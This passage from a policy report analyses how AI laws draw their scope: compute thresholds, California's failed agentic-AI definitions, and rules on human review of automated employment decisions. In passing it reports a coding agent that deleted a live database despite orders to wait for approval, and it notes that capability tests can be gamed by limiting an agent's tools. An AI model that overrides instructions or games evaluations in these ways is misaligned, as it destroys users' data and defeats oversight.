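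*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the initial training. The company is therefore not getting under the threshold by leaving out training that California's definition includes. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

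In California, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however well it performs, and its developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it. A single model above that threshold makes the company a frontier developer, so SB 53 would still cover Anthropic if Nesov is right. The law would not cover a company whose models were equally capable but all stayed below the threshold. Avoiding the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would require a larger cut in compute, because a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations still uses five times that amount.

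### Efficiency or avoidance?

A developer can fall below a threshold because it has learned to train models with less computing power, or because it wants to avoid the law. There is strong evidence that training now takes less computing power. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference in scores came largely from reinforcement learning, which adds to the total that California counts but evidently does not require a bigger model.

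Some designs also use only part of the model for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters in use. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token needs about 4 × 10^24 operations to train on 17 trillion tokens. Using all 400 billion for every token would take ten times as many operations, well over the EU's threshold. Computing power is expensive, so developers have reason to want these savings even without a law.

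*Distillation* is a more deliberate way for a developer to stay below a threshold. The developer trains a large model, has it produce answers, and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model acquires much of the larger one's ability, but its own training takes far fewer operations. California's definition does not mention the compute used to train the larger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Recital 111 of the EU Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which includes the larger model's answers, but does not mention the compute used to train the larger model.

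Distillation would not free a large laboratory from SB 53, because the larger model already makes it a frontier developer. A company that distilled somebody else's model would have a better chance of avoiding the law. But small models are also much cheaper to run, so distillation alone does not show that a company is trying to avoid regulation. Nesov guesses that one recent Claude model was partly distilled from a larger one, and the lower running cost would be enough to explain that.

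A developer near a threshold might also benefit from how it counts its training compute. It has to decide, for example, whether to include abandoned training runs or the many attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, most of which improve the model little. McCandlish had to clarify Anthropic's figure because readers could not tell what it included.

Developers could shrink a model, distill one or adjust their accounts to stay below a legal threshold, but none is publicly known to have done so. The motive also seems weak in California and New York, where the laws mostly require disclosure. A company is unlikely to give up its strongest model to avoid publishing a report about it. The incentive would be greater if crossing a threshold meant a long delay or a ban.

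The two explanations call for different remedies. If training keeps getting cheaper, legislators can lower the threshold, but they will have to keep lowering it, and the law will cover more and more companies. If developers start using distillation to avoid the law, a clause like New York's original one would address that at any threshold.

### Why keep a crude measure?

The Institute for Law & AI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) defends compute thresholds but acknowledges that any particular number will become obsolete. The institute wants a threshold that is "clear, measurable, and verifiable" and correlates with risk. It considers compute, combined with other measures, the best available option for now, and it mostly emphasizes making the number easy to update.

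California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria very well, because developers already need the compute figure for their budgets.

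One weakness of compute as a threshold is that outsiders cannot easily verify it. Kaplan says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Nesov, working partly from prices and hardware, had estimated one series of Claude models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, but after Kaplan's article he concluded that the true figure might be a quarter of that. An error of this size is enough to put a model on the wrong side of California's threshold. An auditor with access to the developer's records could verify the figure, but the public has to rely on what the developer reports.

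Legislators could instead regulate companies and pay less attention to individual models. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, sets out recommendations from November that move in this direction. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. A company could not escape these standards by training its next model more efficiently. But company size is a poor guide to danger, and SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future. In April 2025, the Institute for Law & AI preferred compute thresholds to company-level ones. That preference is harder to defend now that some leading models are below 10^26, although California's existing combination of both tests is still easy to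 apply.

The other alternative is to measure what models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that limiting this measure alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would test the finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, and also measure how much AI contributes to building new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes.

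Tests like these come much closer to measuring agency than a count of operations does, but they are much harder to carry out. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role that policymakers expect them to play. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a paper from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. An agent's score also depends on the tools and running time it is given. A developer that wanted a low score could keep both to a minimum during the test, and its customers could add them back after the sale.

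## California's failed attempt to define agentic AI

In 2026 California considered SB 1106, a bill that would have defined AI agents in state law. A legislature can attach duties directly to such a definition, whereas the EU's list of high-risk uses and compute thresholds don't measure whether software acts by itself. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, told legislators that no other federal or state law in the US defined agents. The bill failed, but it produced four competing definitions that classify ordinary products differently.

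### A privacy bill with new contents

State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1106 in February as a bill about data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they don't deal with directly. It would have cut the time brokers have to process deletion requests from 45 days to 30, according to Mahoney's (2026) memo to the board of the state's privacy agency, *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*. The Senate passed that version 39–0 on 19 May (FastDemocracy, *Data brokers*, 2026).

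On 11 June, after the bill had reached the Assembly, Cabaldon replaced its contents with a definition of agentic AI. The Senate had already passed the bill 39–0, so none of those 39 senators had voted on the definition. The Assembly's analysis of the new text lists that vote on its first page, which could easily lead a reader to think they had endorsed it.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill 12–0 on 1 July, after Cabaldon agreed to substitute a second definition. The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state, places expensive ones on a "suspense file" and decides them together at one hearing. On 13 August, the committee held SB 1106 back. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists the result as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. The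 two-year session has since ended, so enacting the definition would require a new bill.

The bill's wording may have had little to do with its failure. No organisation had registered opposition, and the bill placed no duties on private firms. It directed the state's Office of Emergency Services to consider agentic AI when recommending how to protect critical infrastructure. From July, it also directed the Department of Technology to add state agencies' agentic AI to its existing inventory of automated systems. The appropriations committee may have stopped the bill because this extra work would have cost money, but it has not said so.

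### The June definition

The June text defined agentic AI as "stochastic artificial intelligence" that is capable of all of the following:

- pursuing multistep or abstract objectives through "dynamic task decomposition or delegation", which means working out the steps itself or handing them to other software;
- carrying out actions or tasks, running code externally, using outside tools, making purchases or getting into accounts that require a login;
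- "egressing the network or shell" of the system or its user.

The output of a *stochastic* system depends partly on chance, whereas a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word fragment and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. *Egress* is traffic that leaves a network, such as a request from an office computer to an outside website. A *shell* is a program that passes typed commands to the operating system, which lets its user delete files or start other programs. It is unclear what "egressing" a shell means, because engineers talk about having access to a shell, not about leaving one. Cabaldon may have meant breaking out of a confined environment.

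CAIDP objected that "stochastic" describes today's language models but not every agent on the market. The word would exempt other systems that are just as risky, and an enforcement agency would have to establish how stochastic a product is before it could act. CAIDP did not mention that randomness in a language model is a setting. A developer can make the model always choose the most probable next piece of text. The agent would still make purchases and run code, but its vendor could argue that it was no longer stochastic.

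CAIDP's other main objection was to the word "all", which meant a system had to meet every condition to count as agentic. A system that runs tasks by itself and uses outside services would not qualify if it could not leave its network. A vendor that wants to avoid such a definition needs to fail only one condition and will choose the easiest.

The hiring assistant from earlier sections could fail the planning condition. If the vendor has programmed it to read, score, rank and email in that order, it does not work out any steps itself, even though it rejects applicants without human approval. It meets the condition if the employer only tells it to fill three posts and it works out the steps.

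The June text allowed for products made of several parts, since a system could have the three capabilities "alone or in conjunction with other agentic artificial intelligence". But this wording is circular because it relies on the term being defined. If a vendor split its product into one program that plans, one that acts and one that connects to the internet, none would have all three capabilities alone, so none would count as the "other agentic artificial intelligence" that the rest need to qualify. A court could treat the three programs as one system, as the European Commission proposes to do for high-risk uses, but the June text contained no such instruction.

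### The July definition

Cabaldon's second version dropped "stochastic" and used plainer language. An AI system would be agentic if it could pursue multistep or abstract goals by "independently breaking them into tasks or delegating them", adjust its behaviour to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and "act in the world". Executing code, using tools and making purchases became examples of acting, and a system no longer had to leave the network to qualify. The last example, "or operating outside its own", is missing a noun, presumably "network" or "environment". The amended bill went to the Appropriations Committee with the phrase still incomplete.

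The July text made changing behaviour without the user's consent part of the test, whereas in June it was only something a system's planning "may include". The vendor of a shopping agent could add an approval button to each step and argue that its product waits for consent.

A regulator could reasonably reply that the definition covers systems that *can* act this way. If a customer can switch the approvals off, the agent can act without them. An agent told to wait for approval may also still be able to proceed without it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2025 incident in which a Replit coding agent, which software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing, deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. On the better reading, then, a product would fall outside the July definition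 only if the program around the model blocks every unapproved action, though the bill did not say so explicitly.

Both versions excluded systems that respond only to the user's direct prompts and have neither network egress nor shell access. In the June version, the exclusion had almost no effect because such a system already failed the third condition. The July version dropped that condition, so the exclusion could determine whether a system met the definition. Cabaldon also changed the exclusion's wording from a system that "can respond only" to prompts to one that "only responds" to them, which makes it easier to argue from how a product normally behaves.

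What counts as responding to a direct prompt is also unclear. "Find me a flight under $400 and book it" is a direct instruction, and most agents start work after an instruction like this. If that is enough, most agents meet the first half of the exclusion, and whether they are excluded depends only on their network and shell access. A vendor could disconnect its coding agent from the internet, replace the shell with a narrower function that only runs tests, and claim the exclusion for a product that plans and works for hours. If "direct" instead means one task per prompt, almost no system that meets the main definition could qualify for the exclusion.

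### Two alternatives

The committee's staff called the June definition "neither simple nor broad" and suggested their own, based on features that the OECD's report on agentic AI had found in academic definitions. They defined agentic AI as an AI system "composed of one or more agents" that pursue complex objectives "autonomously or semi-autonomously". The agents must be able to break work into tasks, adjust when circumstances change, and "select, direct, or execute actions".

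The word "semi-autonomously" would defeat the approval-button argument, and "one or more" means a vendor gains nothing by merging several agents into one. But the staff did not define "agents", so a vendor could deny that its product contains any. "Select" is also very broad. A chatbot that plans a kitchen renovation and revises the plan when the user reports a delay has arguably broken down a task, adapted and selected actions, even though it has only written text.

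CAIDP proposed a list joined by "or", so a system would need only one of several features, such as planning and executing tasks with minimal human intervention. This addresses its complaint about the word "all". However, CAIDP limited the whole definition to AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents", which brings the same problem back. The definition would exclude a single agent that spent freely on a customer's credit card, and a vendor with three coordinated agents could avoid it by combining them into one.

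### Four products

The table applies the two versions of the bill and the staff's suggestion to four products. The coding agent works in a *sandbox*, an environment with its own shell and no outside connections. The shopping agent compares websites and pays with a stored card. The trading program uses a trained model to forecast prices, splits a large order into small ones and adjusts them as the market moves. The program always places the same orders when given the same data.

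| Product | June text | July text | Staff's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | No: it cannot act or leave its network | No: it cannot act in the world | Probably not: it only writes text |
| Coding agent in a sandbox | No: it cannot leave the sandbox | Probably: it executes code and has a shell | Yes |
| Shopping agent | Yes: it meets every condition | Yes, unless it must wait for consent | Yes, even if it waits for consent |
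| Deterministic trading program | No: it is not stochastic | Yes: it splits up the order, adjusts and trades | Yes |

CAIDP's alternative would cover none of the four, provided that each runs as a single agent.

The June text has its strangest result for the trading program, which can lose a great deal of money in seconds but falls outside the definition, only because it is predictable. Some traders randomize the size of their orders to hide what they are doing. If this program did the same, it would become stochastic, and therefore agentic, without becoming noticeably more dangerous.

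Sandboxing is a better reason to treat a product differently than turning off a language model's randomness, because only sandboxing makes the product safer. Under the June text, the coding agent would become agentic as soon as its vendor let it download a software library from the internet. A vendor that kept the agent in the sandbox to avoid the definition would lose a useful feature, but the agent would also be unable to reach a customer's live database.

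The shopping agent's vendor could probably avoid coverage under the June text most easily by fixing the order of the agent's steps (search, compare, pay), so that it no longer plans anything. Removing the purchase function would not be enough, because using outside tools is also a listed action, and any one listed action meets the condition. Under the July text, the vendor would more likely require customer approvals, which could protect customers if they read what they approve.

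If the chatbot's developer adds web search, the chatbot can divide a question into several searches, change them as results arrive, and use an outside tool without waiting for the user. It then appears to meet every part of the July definition, and the exclusion doesn't apply because the chatbot now sends requests over the network. Many popular chatbots already search the web this way, so the July text could cover them too.

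### What a broad definition costs

The committee's staff would probably accept that result. They argue that an umbrella definition should be simple, because a firm's obligations and liability may depend on it, and that firms and courts should not have to "parse highly technical questions about system design". They also want it to be broad, because a definition tied to the technical features of today's systems goes out of date when developers change those features. They recommend defining a system by "what a system does, rather than how it does it".

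The staff's advice is good protection against relabeling. Under their wording, a vendor couldn't avoid the definition by setting a model's randomness to zero or merging three agents into one, because these steps change how a product works but not what it does. The advice is less useful on planning, which depends partly on how a system works. A firm whose software follows a fixed sequence could still claim that it does not "decompose tasks".

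SB 1106 attached very few duties to its definition, so the definition's breadth would have caused few problems outside the inventory. For the inventory, state officials would have had to describe each agentic system's uses, the alternatives to it, any research on how well it works, and the measures against its risks. If a chatbot with web search is agentic, the inventory could have included the assistant on an ordinary clerk's computer.

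The staff answer that later statutes can narrow the term, for example by defining a "covered AI system". But the drafters of each later law have to do this, and they may do it badly. California's SB 7, a 2025 bill on automated decisions about workers, illustrates this risk. CalChamber's *Vague, Broad Definitions Plague Bills to Regulate AI* (2025), from the state's main business lobby, objected that the bill covered even minor employment-related decisions and allowed almost anyone to sue. According to CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, the bill would have applied to an automatic scheduler. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, citing overly broad restrictions on businesses. The two lobbies had an interest in picking trivial examples, and a worker whose shifts keep changing may not find scheduling trivial. Still, the veto left workers without any of the bill's protections, even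 for the most serious decisions.

Industry complaints about breadth are not always convincing. In a letter about AB 1064, a bill on children and "companion chatbots", CCIA (2025) warned that the definition might in practice cover effectively all chatbots, including those used for customer service. But by CCIA's own summary, a companion chatbot had to meet a user's social needs, seem human and sustain a relationship over several interactions. A bot that tracks parcels would probably not meet the first condition. Requiring all three conditions protects such products, but it also gives the maker of a real companion chatbot more grounds to argue that the definition doesn't apply.

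Firms therefore still have an incentive to avoid being covered, even when the definition is broad. The argument shifts to whatever narrower test the later law adds, and firms can adjust their products to that test.

### Agents in other state measures

States have mostly dealt with agents by addressing particular problems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private AI development or use, and treated agentic AI as an "emerging governance question". Measures that name agents include Illinois's HB 3021 and a Delaware resolution on a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators supervise trials of new products.

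California did enact another bill by Cabaldon that names agents, SB 1159. The Assembly passed it 74–0 on 13 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), the same day that SB 1106 stalled. Newsom signed it on 30 September. Under the final text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) page, a "person" who may request public records or comment on proposed rules does not include "artificial intelligence systems, autonomous agents, robots, or other nonhuman entities".

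The law responds to automated lobbying. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes how Southern California's air quality agency received more than 20,000 apparently AI-generated comments in 2025 opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances. The agency's agenda items usually attract a handful of comments. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments.

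SB 1159's amendment to the Public Records Act defines artificial intelligence but not "autonomous agents". The California Legislature's Senate-stage analysis, *SB 1159*, describes agents as able to browse websites, fill out forms and submit text "without pausing for human review", but the definition does not include this description. The omission probably matters little, because an autonomous agent built on AI is already an AI system, and the phrase "other nonhuman entities" would cover any other agent.

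The original exclusion was broad, and two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill as a barrier to public participation. The committee responded before the bill passed by letting people use AI and agents for their own dealings with government. The enacted text allows this as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". This is the kind of narrowing that SB 1106's staff had in mind.

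The volume test also avoids the question of what an agent is. A resident's agent may file one records request, but filing 4,000 in a week is a problem for the resident, whether the agent planned the requests alone or the resident dictated every word. An agency can count requests without examining the software or reading its marketing, although the law does not define how many are ordinary.

A lobbying firm could try to pass the test by submitting its comments under thousands of names, so that each person appears to have written once. SB 1159 separately prohibits knowingly using AI to give the false impression that a real person took part, which covers using the names of people who never agreed. The law less clearly applies to a firm that persuades 20,000 real people to click a button and has an agent write a different letter for each of them.

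## Colorado and California laws that ask how much a human decides

Colorado and California have adopted three sets of rules for decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or loses a job. The rules do not define what an agent is. A firm's duties depend instead on how much the software contributes to the decision and how much a person does. The final version of each set is narrower than the first.

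Suppose a warehouse company has employees in both states in autumn 2027, when all three sets of rules are due to be in force. Its software tracks how fast they work and how often they are late, and recommends dismissing 200 of them. A manager approves all 200 dismissals in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each.

### Colorado: from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's first AI Act, SB 24-205, became law in 2024. It covered AI systems that made a consequential decision, such as whether to hire or lend, or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A factor was substantial if it was generated by an AI system, helped make the decision and could alter the outcome. The act expressly included recommendations used as a basis for the decision. Firms that used such systems would have had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and take reasonable care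 to prevent discrimination.

The act never took effect. Many technology companies warned that it would lead firms to avoid Colorado, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. They negotiated for several years with groups that wanted more regulation before the state replaced the act. After a federal lawsuit challenged the act, the state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it in the summer of 2026, according to another firm, Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

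The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that firms use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. To meet this test, the technology's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome. Ranking, scoring and recommending count as ways of affecting the outcome, but clerical uses do not.

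The 2024 test required only that the output could have changed the decision, but now the output must actually affect it. If a loan officer decides to refuse an application and then reads a score that agrees with her, the score could have changed her mind but did not. The warehouse company might similarly argue that its manager would have dismissed the same 200 people anyway. It would need evidence, such as a list the manager wrote before seeing the software's, because the act names recommendations as a form of influence.

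The cut in duties matters more than the change in wording. Firms no longer have to assess a system's impact or run a risk management programme. They must tell people that they use the software, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and let people correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

The act also excludes tools that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The warehouse company could therefore delete the word "dismiss" from its software and show the manager a page of facts about each employee. If the software still put the slowest employees at the top, it would be ranking them, and the exclusion should not apply. A plain alphabetical list would probably qualify, and the manager, rather than the software, would then have to work out whom to dismiss.

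Colorado's law has a separate exclusion for general chatbots, which applies if nobody markets, configures or intends the chatbot for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits that use. Like the EU's treatment of general-purpose systems, this benefits vendors who choose their wording carefully. But the exclusion depends on the intentions of "a person", not only the vendor's, so an employer who configures a chatbot to pick employees for dismissal may lose it.

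### California's privacy rules: "substantially replace"

The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed a test almost as broad as Colorado's. Its November 2024 draft covered technology that replaced human decision-making or would "substantially facilitate" it, which meant that a person used the output as a key factor. The rules that the agency's board adopted on 24 July 2025 cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the new definition, under which a business substantially replaces a person if it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a human reviewer must:

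- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules cover software that does 95% of the work unless the reviewer meets all three conditions, so "substantially" does not have its usual meaning of roughly "mostly" here. Only a business that is covered must give notice before using the software, let people opt out or appeal to a human in many cases, and explain on request how the software reached its result.

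The California Privacy Protection Agency gives its reasons in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. It wanted to focus on a "higher-risk use" of the technology, simplify the rules for businesses, and bring them closer to those of other jurisdictions. It may return to the definition later. The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list of significant decisions, and deleted language about evaluating the need for human involvement from the rules on risk assessments.

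Business groups, state legislators and Governor Newsom had pressed for narrower rules, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025). Businesses and their representatives had submitted 90% of the comments on the draft before the agency held listening sessions. Newsom wrote to the agency in support of the cuts about a week after nearly 30 unions and advocacy groups had asked it not to weaken the rules. Agency staff estimated that the changes would exempt 90% of the businesses initially required to comply and reduce first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million.

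That is a drop of 83%, the same saving National Law Review gives for the automated decision rules alone. The estimate does not isolate the effect of replacing "facilitate" with "replace", because the agency dropped its rules on behavioural advertising at the same time. Even so, few regulators have published a figure for how many firms a redrawn definition exempts, and this one is very large.

Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, defends the change, arguing that a decision is automated only if technology makes it, not if technology helps a person make it. It also considers the new test much easier to administer, because nobody has to judge how far a score "facilitated" a decision. According to Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (2025), Swati Chintala of the advocacy group TechEquity told the board that an employer could "self-certify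 itself out of coverage". Consumer Watchdog likewise fears, in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, that companies will have people monitor decisions "in name only".

Under the text of the rules, a reviewer who approves everything unread does not count, because that person has not analysed anything. Chintala's objection still applies, because the business judges for itself whether its reviewer meets the conditions, much as employers do under New York City's hiring law. Project DISCO's claim about ease also looks too optimistic. Regulators no longer have to measure how much the software influenced the reviewer, but they now have to find out how carefully the reviewer read the file, which may be just as hard.

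### SB 947: "solely" and "primarily"

After Newsom vetoed SB 7, the 2025 bill on automated decisions about workers, State Senator Jerry McNerney tried again with SB 947. The bill's source was the California Federation of Labor Unions, according to the California Legislature (2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. It covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring, so it does not affect the hiring assistant from earlier sections.

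The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), combines a broad definition with narrower duties, as the staff analysing SB 1106 recommended. It defines an automated decision system much as the state's inventory law does, so software that only assists a person counts. An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. EU data protection law also uses the word "solely" for automated decisions. An employer that relies "primarily" on a system must direct a human to corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if the human cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The act does not define "solely" or "primarily".

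Legislators weakened the corroboration duty in two steps. The March version required an employer to order an "independent investigation" whenever it used a system's output "to assist" in such a decision, according to the California Legislature's analysis. By June, the legislature's analysis shows, the duty applied only to employers that relied "primarily" on the output. The final text also drops the independent investigation and lets the human corroborate the decision with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output".

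This lets a reviewer check the software against its own data. Suppose the software recommends dismissing an employee who scanned 61 parcels an hour when the target was 80. A manager who opens the record and sees 61 has arguably corroborated the decision, but she has not found out whether the scanner was faulty or the employee was recovering from an injury. An independent investigation would have been much more likely to discover either. The press release *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) describes a duty of human verification whenever employers use such systems "to assist" in dismissals. The March version required verification in all such cases, but the version that passed does not.

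Earlier versions also protected independent contractors, including from "deactivation" (when a gig company cuts off a worker's access to its app), but the final act protects only employees. Legislators also removed workers' right to sue and a ban on using predictions of workers' behaviour to make employment decisions. An earlier version entitled employees to a copy of the data the system used about them, but the final act lets them request only a description. The amendments include no reasons for these changes, but employers had lobbied against the bill, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) records that the association opposed it through a coalition.

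One change helps employees by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met the act's requirements. The clause mistakenly begins by referring to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the act no longer covers deactivation. An employer could therefore argue that the burden never shifts for dismissals, but a court would probably reject this because the same sentence ends by referring to a "disciplinary or termination decision".

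### Two hundred approvals in an hour

The manager's hour of approvals has a different legal effect under each set of rules.

| Rules | Does the approval take the company out of scope? | What the company owes if covered |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No, because the recommendations influenced the outcome | Notice, an explanation within 30 days, data correction, and human review where commercially reasonable |
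| California privacy rules | Only if the manager meets all three conditions | Notice, an opt-out or appeal in many cases, and an explanation on request |
| California SB 947 | It helps with "solely" but not with "primarily" | Corroboration, a written notice, and a description of the employee's data |

In Colorado the company gains nothing by adding an approval step, so it has little reason to stage one. Under California's privacy rules, whether the company has any duties depends on the approval. SB 947 falls between the two. The company will say that it did not rely solely on the software because a person approved each dismissal. But it would have trouble denying that it relied primarily on software that chose every name on the list, and would then have to show that 18 seconds was enough to corroborate each choice.

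To decide whether the manager was involved, an investigator would start with the system's logs. They might show which files she opened, for how long, and whether she approved people one at a time or all at once with a single button. The times alone can be misleading, because a manager who spent the previous week reading personnel files might record all her decisions in an hour. Calendars, notes and emails to supervisors could confirm that she had done that reading. Training records and the company's rules would show whether she understood the output and could reject it. It would count against the company if she had to justify each rejection in writing but not each approval.

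The number of rejections is useful evidence only if the investigator knows roughly how often the software is wrong. Suppose ten of the 200 recommendations are mistaken, and a careful manager has an even chance of spotting each mistake. She would miss all ten with probability 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000, so approving all 200 would be strong evidence that a manager was not reading carefully. If only two recommendations are mistaken, a careful manager would miss both a quarter of the time, so approving all 200 would be weak evidence.

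### Do human reviewers change the outcome?

In the experiment closest to this example, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025, *No Thoughts Just AI*) had 528 people screen job applicants for 16 occupations, with recommendations from simulated AI systems. The candidates were equally qualified, but some of the systems favoured one racial group. Participants chose candidates from each group at about equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased system, but with a biased system they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed the recommendations even when they considered them poor or unimportant.

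The participants were not professional recruiters and no real jobs depended on their choices, so the 90% figure may not apply to a personnel department. The study still weakens the case for laws that rely on a reviewer's presence, because its reviewers had full authority to disagree and no employer rushing them.

Pressure from an employer can make review almost meaningless. ProPublica's investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) found that over two months, doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, denied more than 300,000 claims that software had flagged for a mismatch between the diagnosis and the treatment. The doctors were qualified to judge the claims and had the authority to approve them, but they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The warehouse manager took 15 times as long. Cigna disputed the report and said the process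 sped up payment for routine care.

Other reviewers do correct software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A risk score helps them decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault had made some of the displayed scores wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records.

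This supports the case for a review duty, provided the reviewer has real authority, enough time and information that the software did not supply. Allegheny's staff had such information, while Cigna's doctors did not open the patient's file. The final text of SB 947 also allows a manager to conduct a review without such information.

### What the laws do to make review real

Colorado has the most demanding definition of review. A reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available "primary evidence" and understand the main factors behind the output. For a dismissed warehouse employee, the primary evidence might include shift records and a supervisor's account of the faulty scanner. The reviewer must also "not default to the system output", which addresses the behaviour Wilson and colleagues observed.

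This review is a weak safeguard because Colorado requires it only after an adverse decision, if the person asks, and "to the extent commercially reasonable". If all 200 employees asked and each review took half an hour, the company would need 100 hours. The company, which spent one hour on the original decisions, could argue that this is unreasonable. The act required the attorney general to adopt rules on the review right by 1 January 2027, and those rules could settle whether an employer may cite the number of people it dismissed as a reason not to review their cases.

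California's privacy rules require the reviewer to have authority and to do the analysis before the decision. They also give businesses a good incentive to provide genuine review, because those that do avoid the other duties. SB 947 does not require training or explicitly require that the reviewer have authority, but it prohibits the employer from using output that the reviewer rejects. Its burden of proof gives employers a reason to keep detailed records of each review. It also prohibits retaliation against employees who help enforce it, which might protect a manager who refuses to approve a dismissal. None of the three sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload.

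A regulator could test reviewers directly by requiring firms to plant wrong recommendations and report how many the reviewers catch. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He proposes a related requirement, that agencies show oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The Colorado attorney general may adopt "objective indicators" of when software materially influences a decision, and a test with planted errors could supply one.

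Enforcement will probably be light at first. SB 947's civil penalty is $500 per violation, or $100,000 for the warehouse company if each dismissal counts as one violation, and courts can add punitive damages. Even $100,000 is far more than 100 hours of a manager's time would cost, so the penalty could deter firms if the state caught them often. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, most firms will get 60 days to correct a violation that the attorney general considers curable. The legislature has given the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work will take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

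## New York City's hiring law and employers who classify themselves

California's privacy rules let a business judge whether its own reviewer does enough to keep it outside the rules. Employers in New York City have made a similar judgment about their hiring software since July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have examined the results.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools". These use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, which the employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law covers hiring and promotion but not dismissal. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates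 who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. Candidates may ask for an alternative process, but the city's rules don't oblige the employer to offer one.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts as a new violation.

### What a bias audit measures

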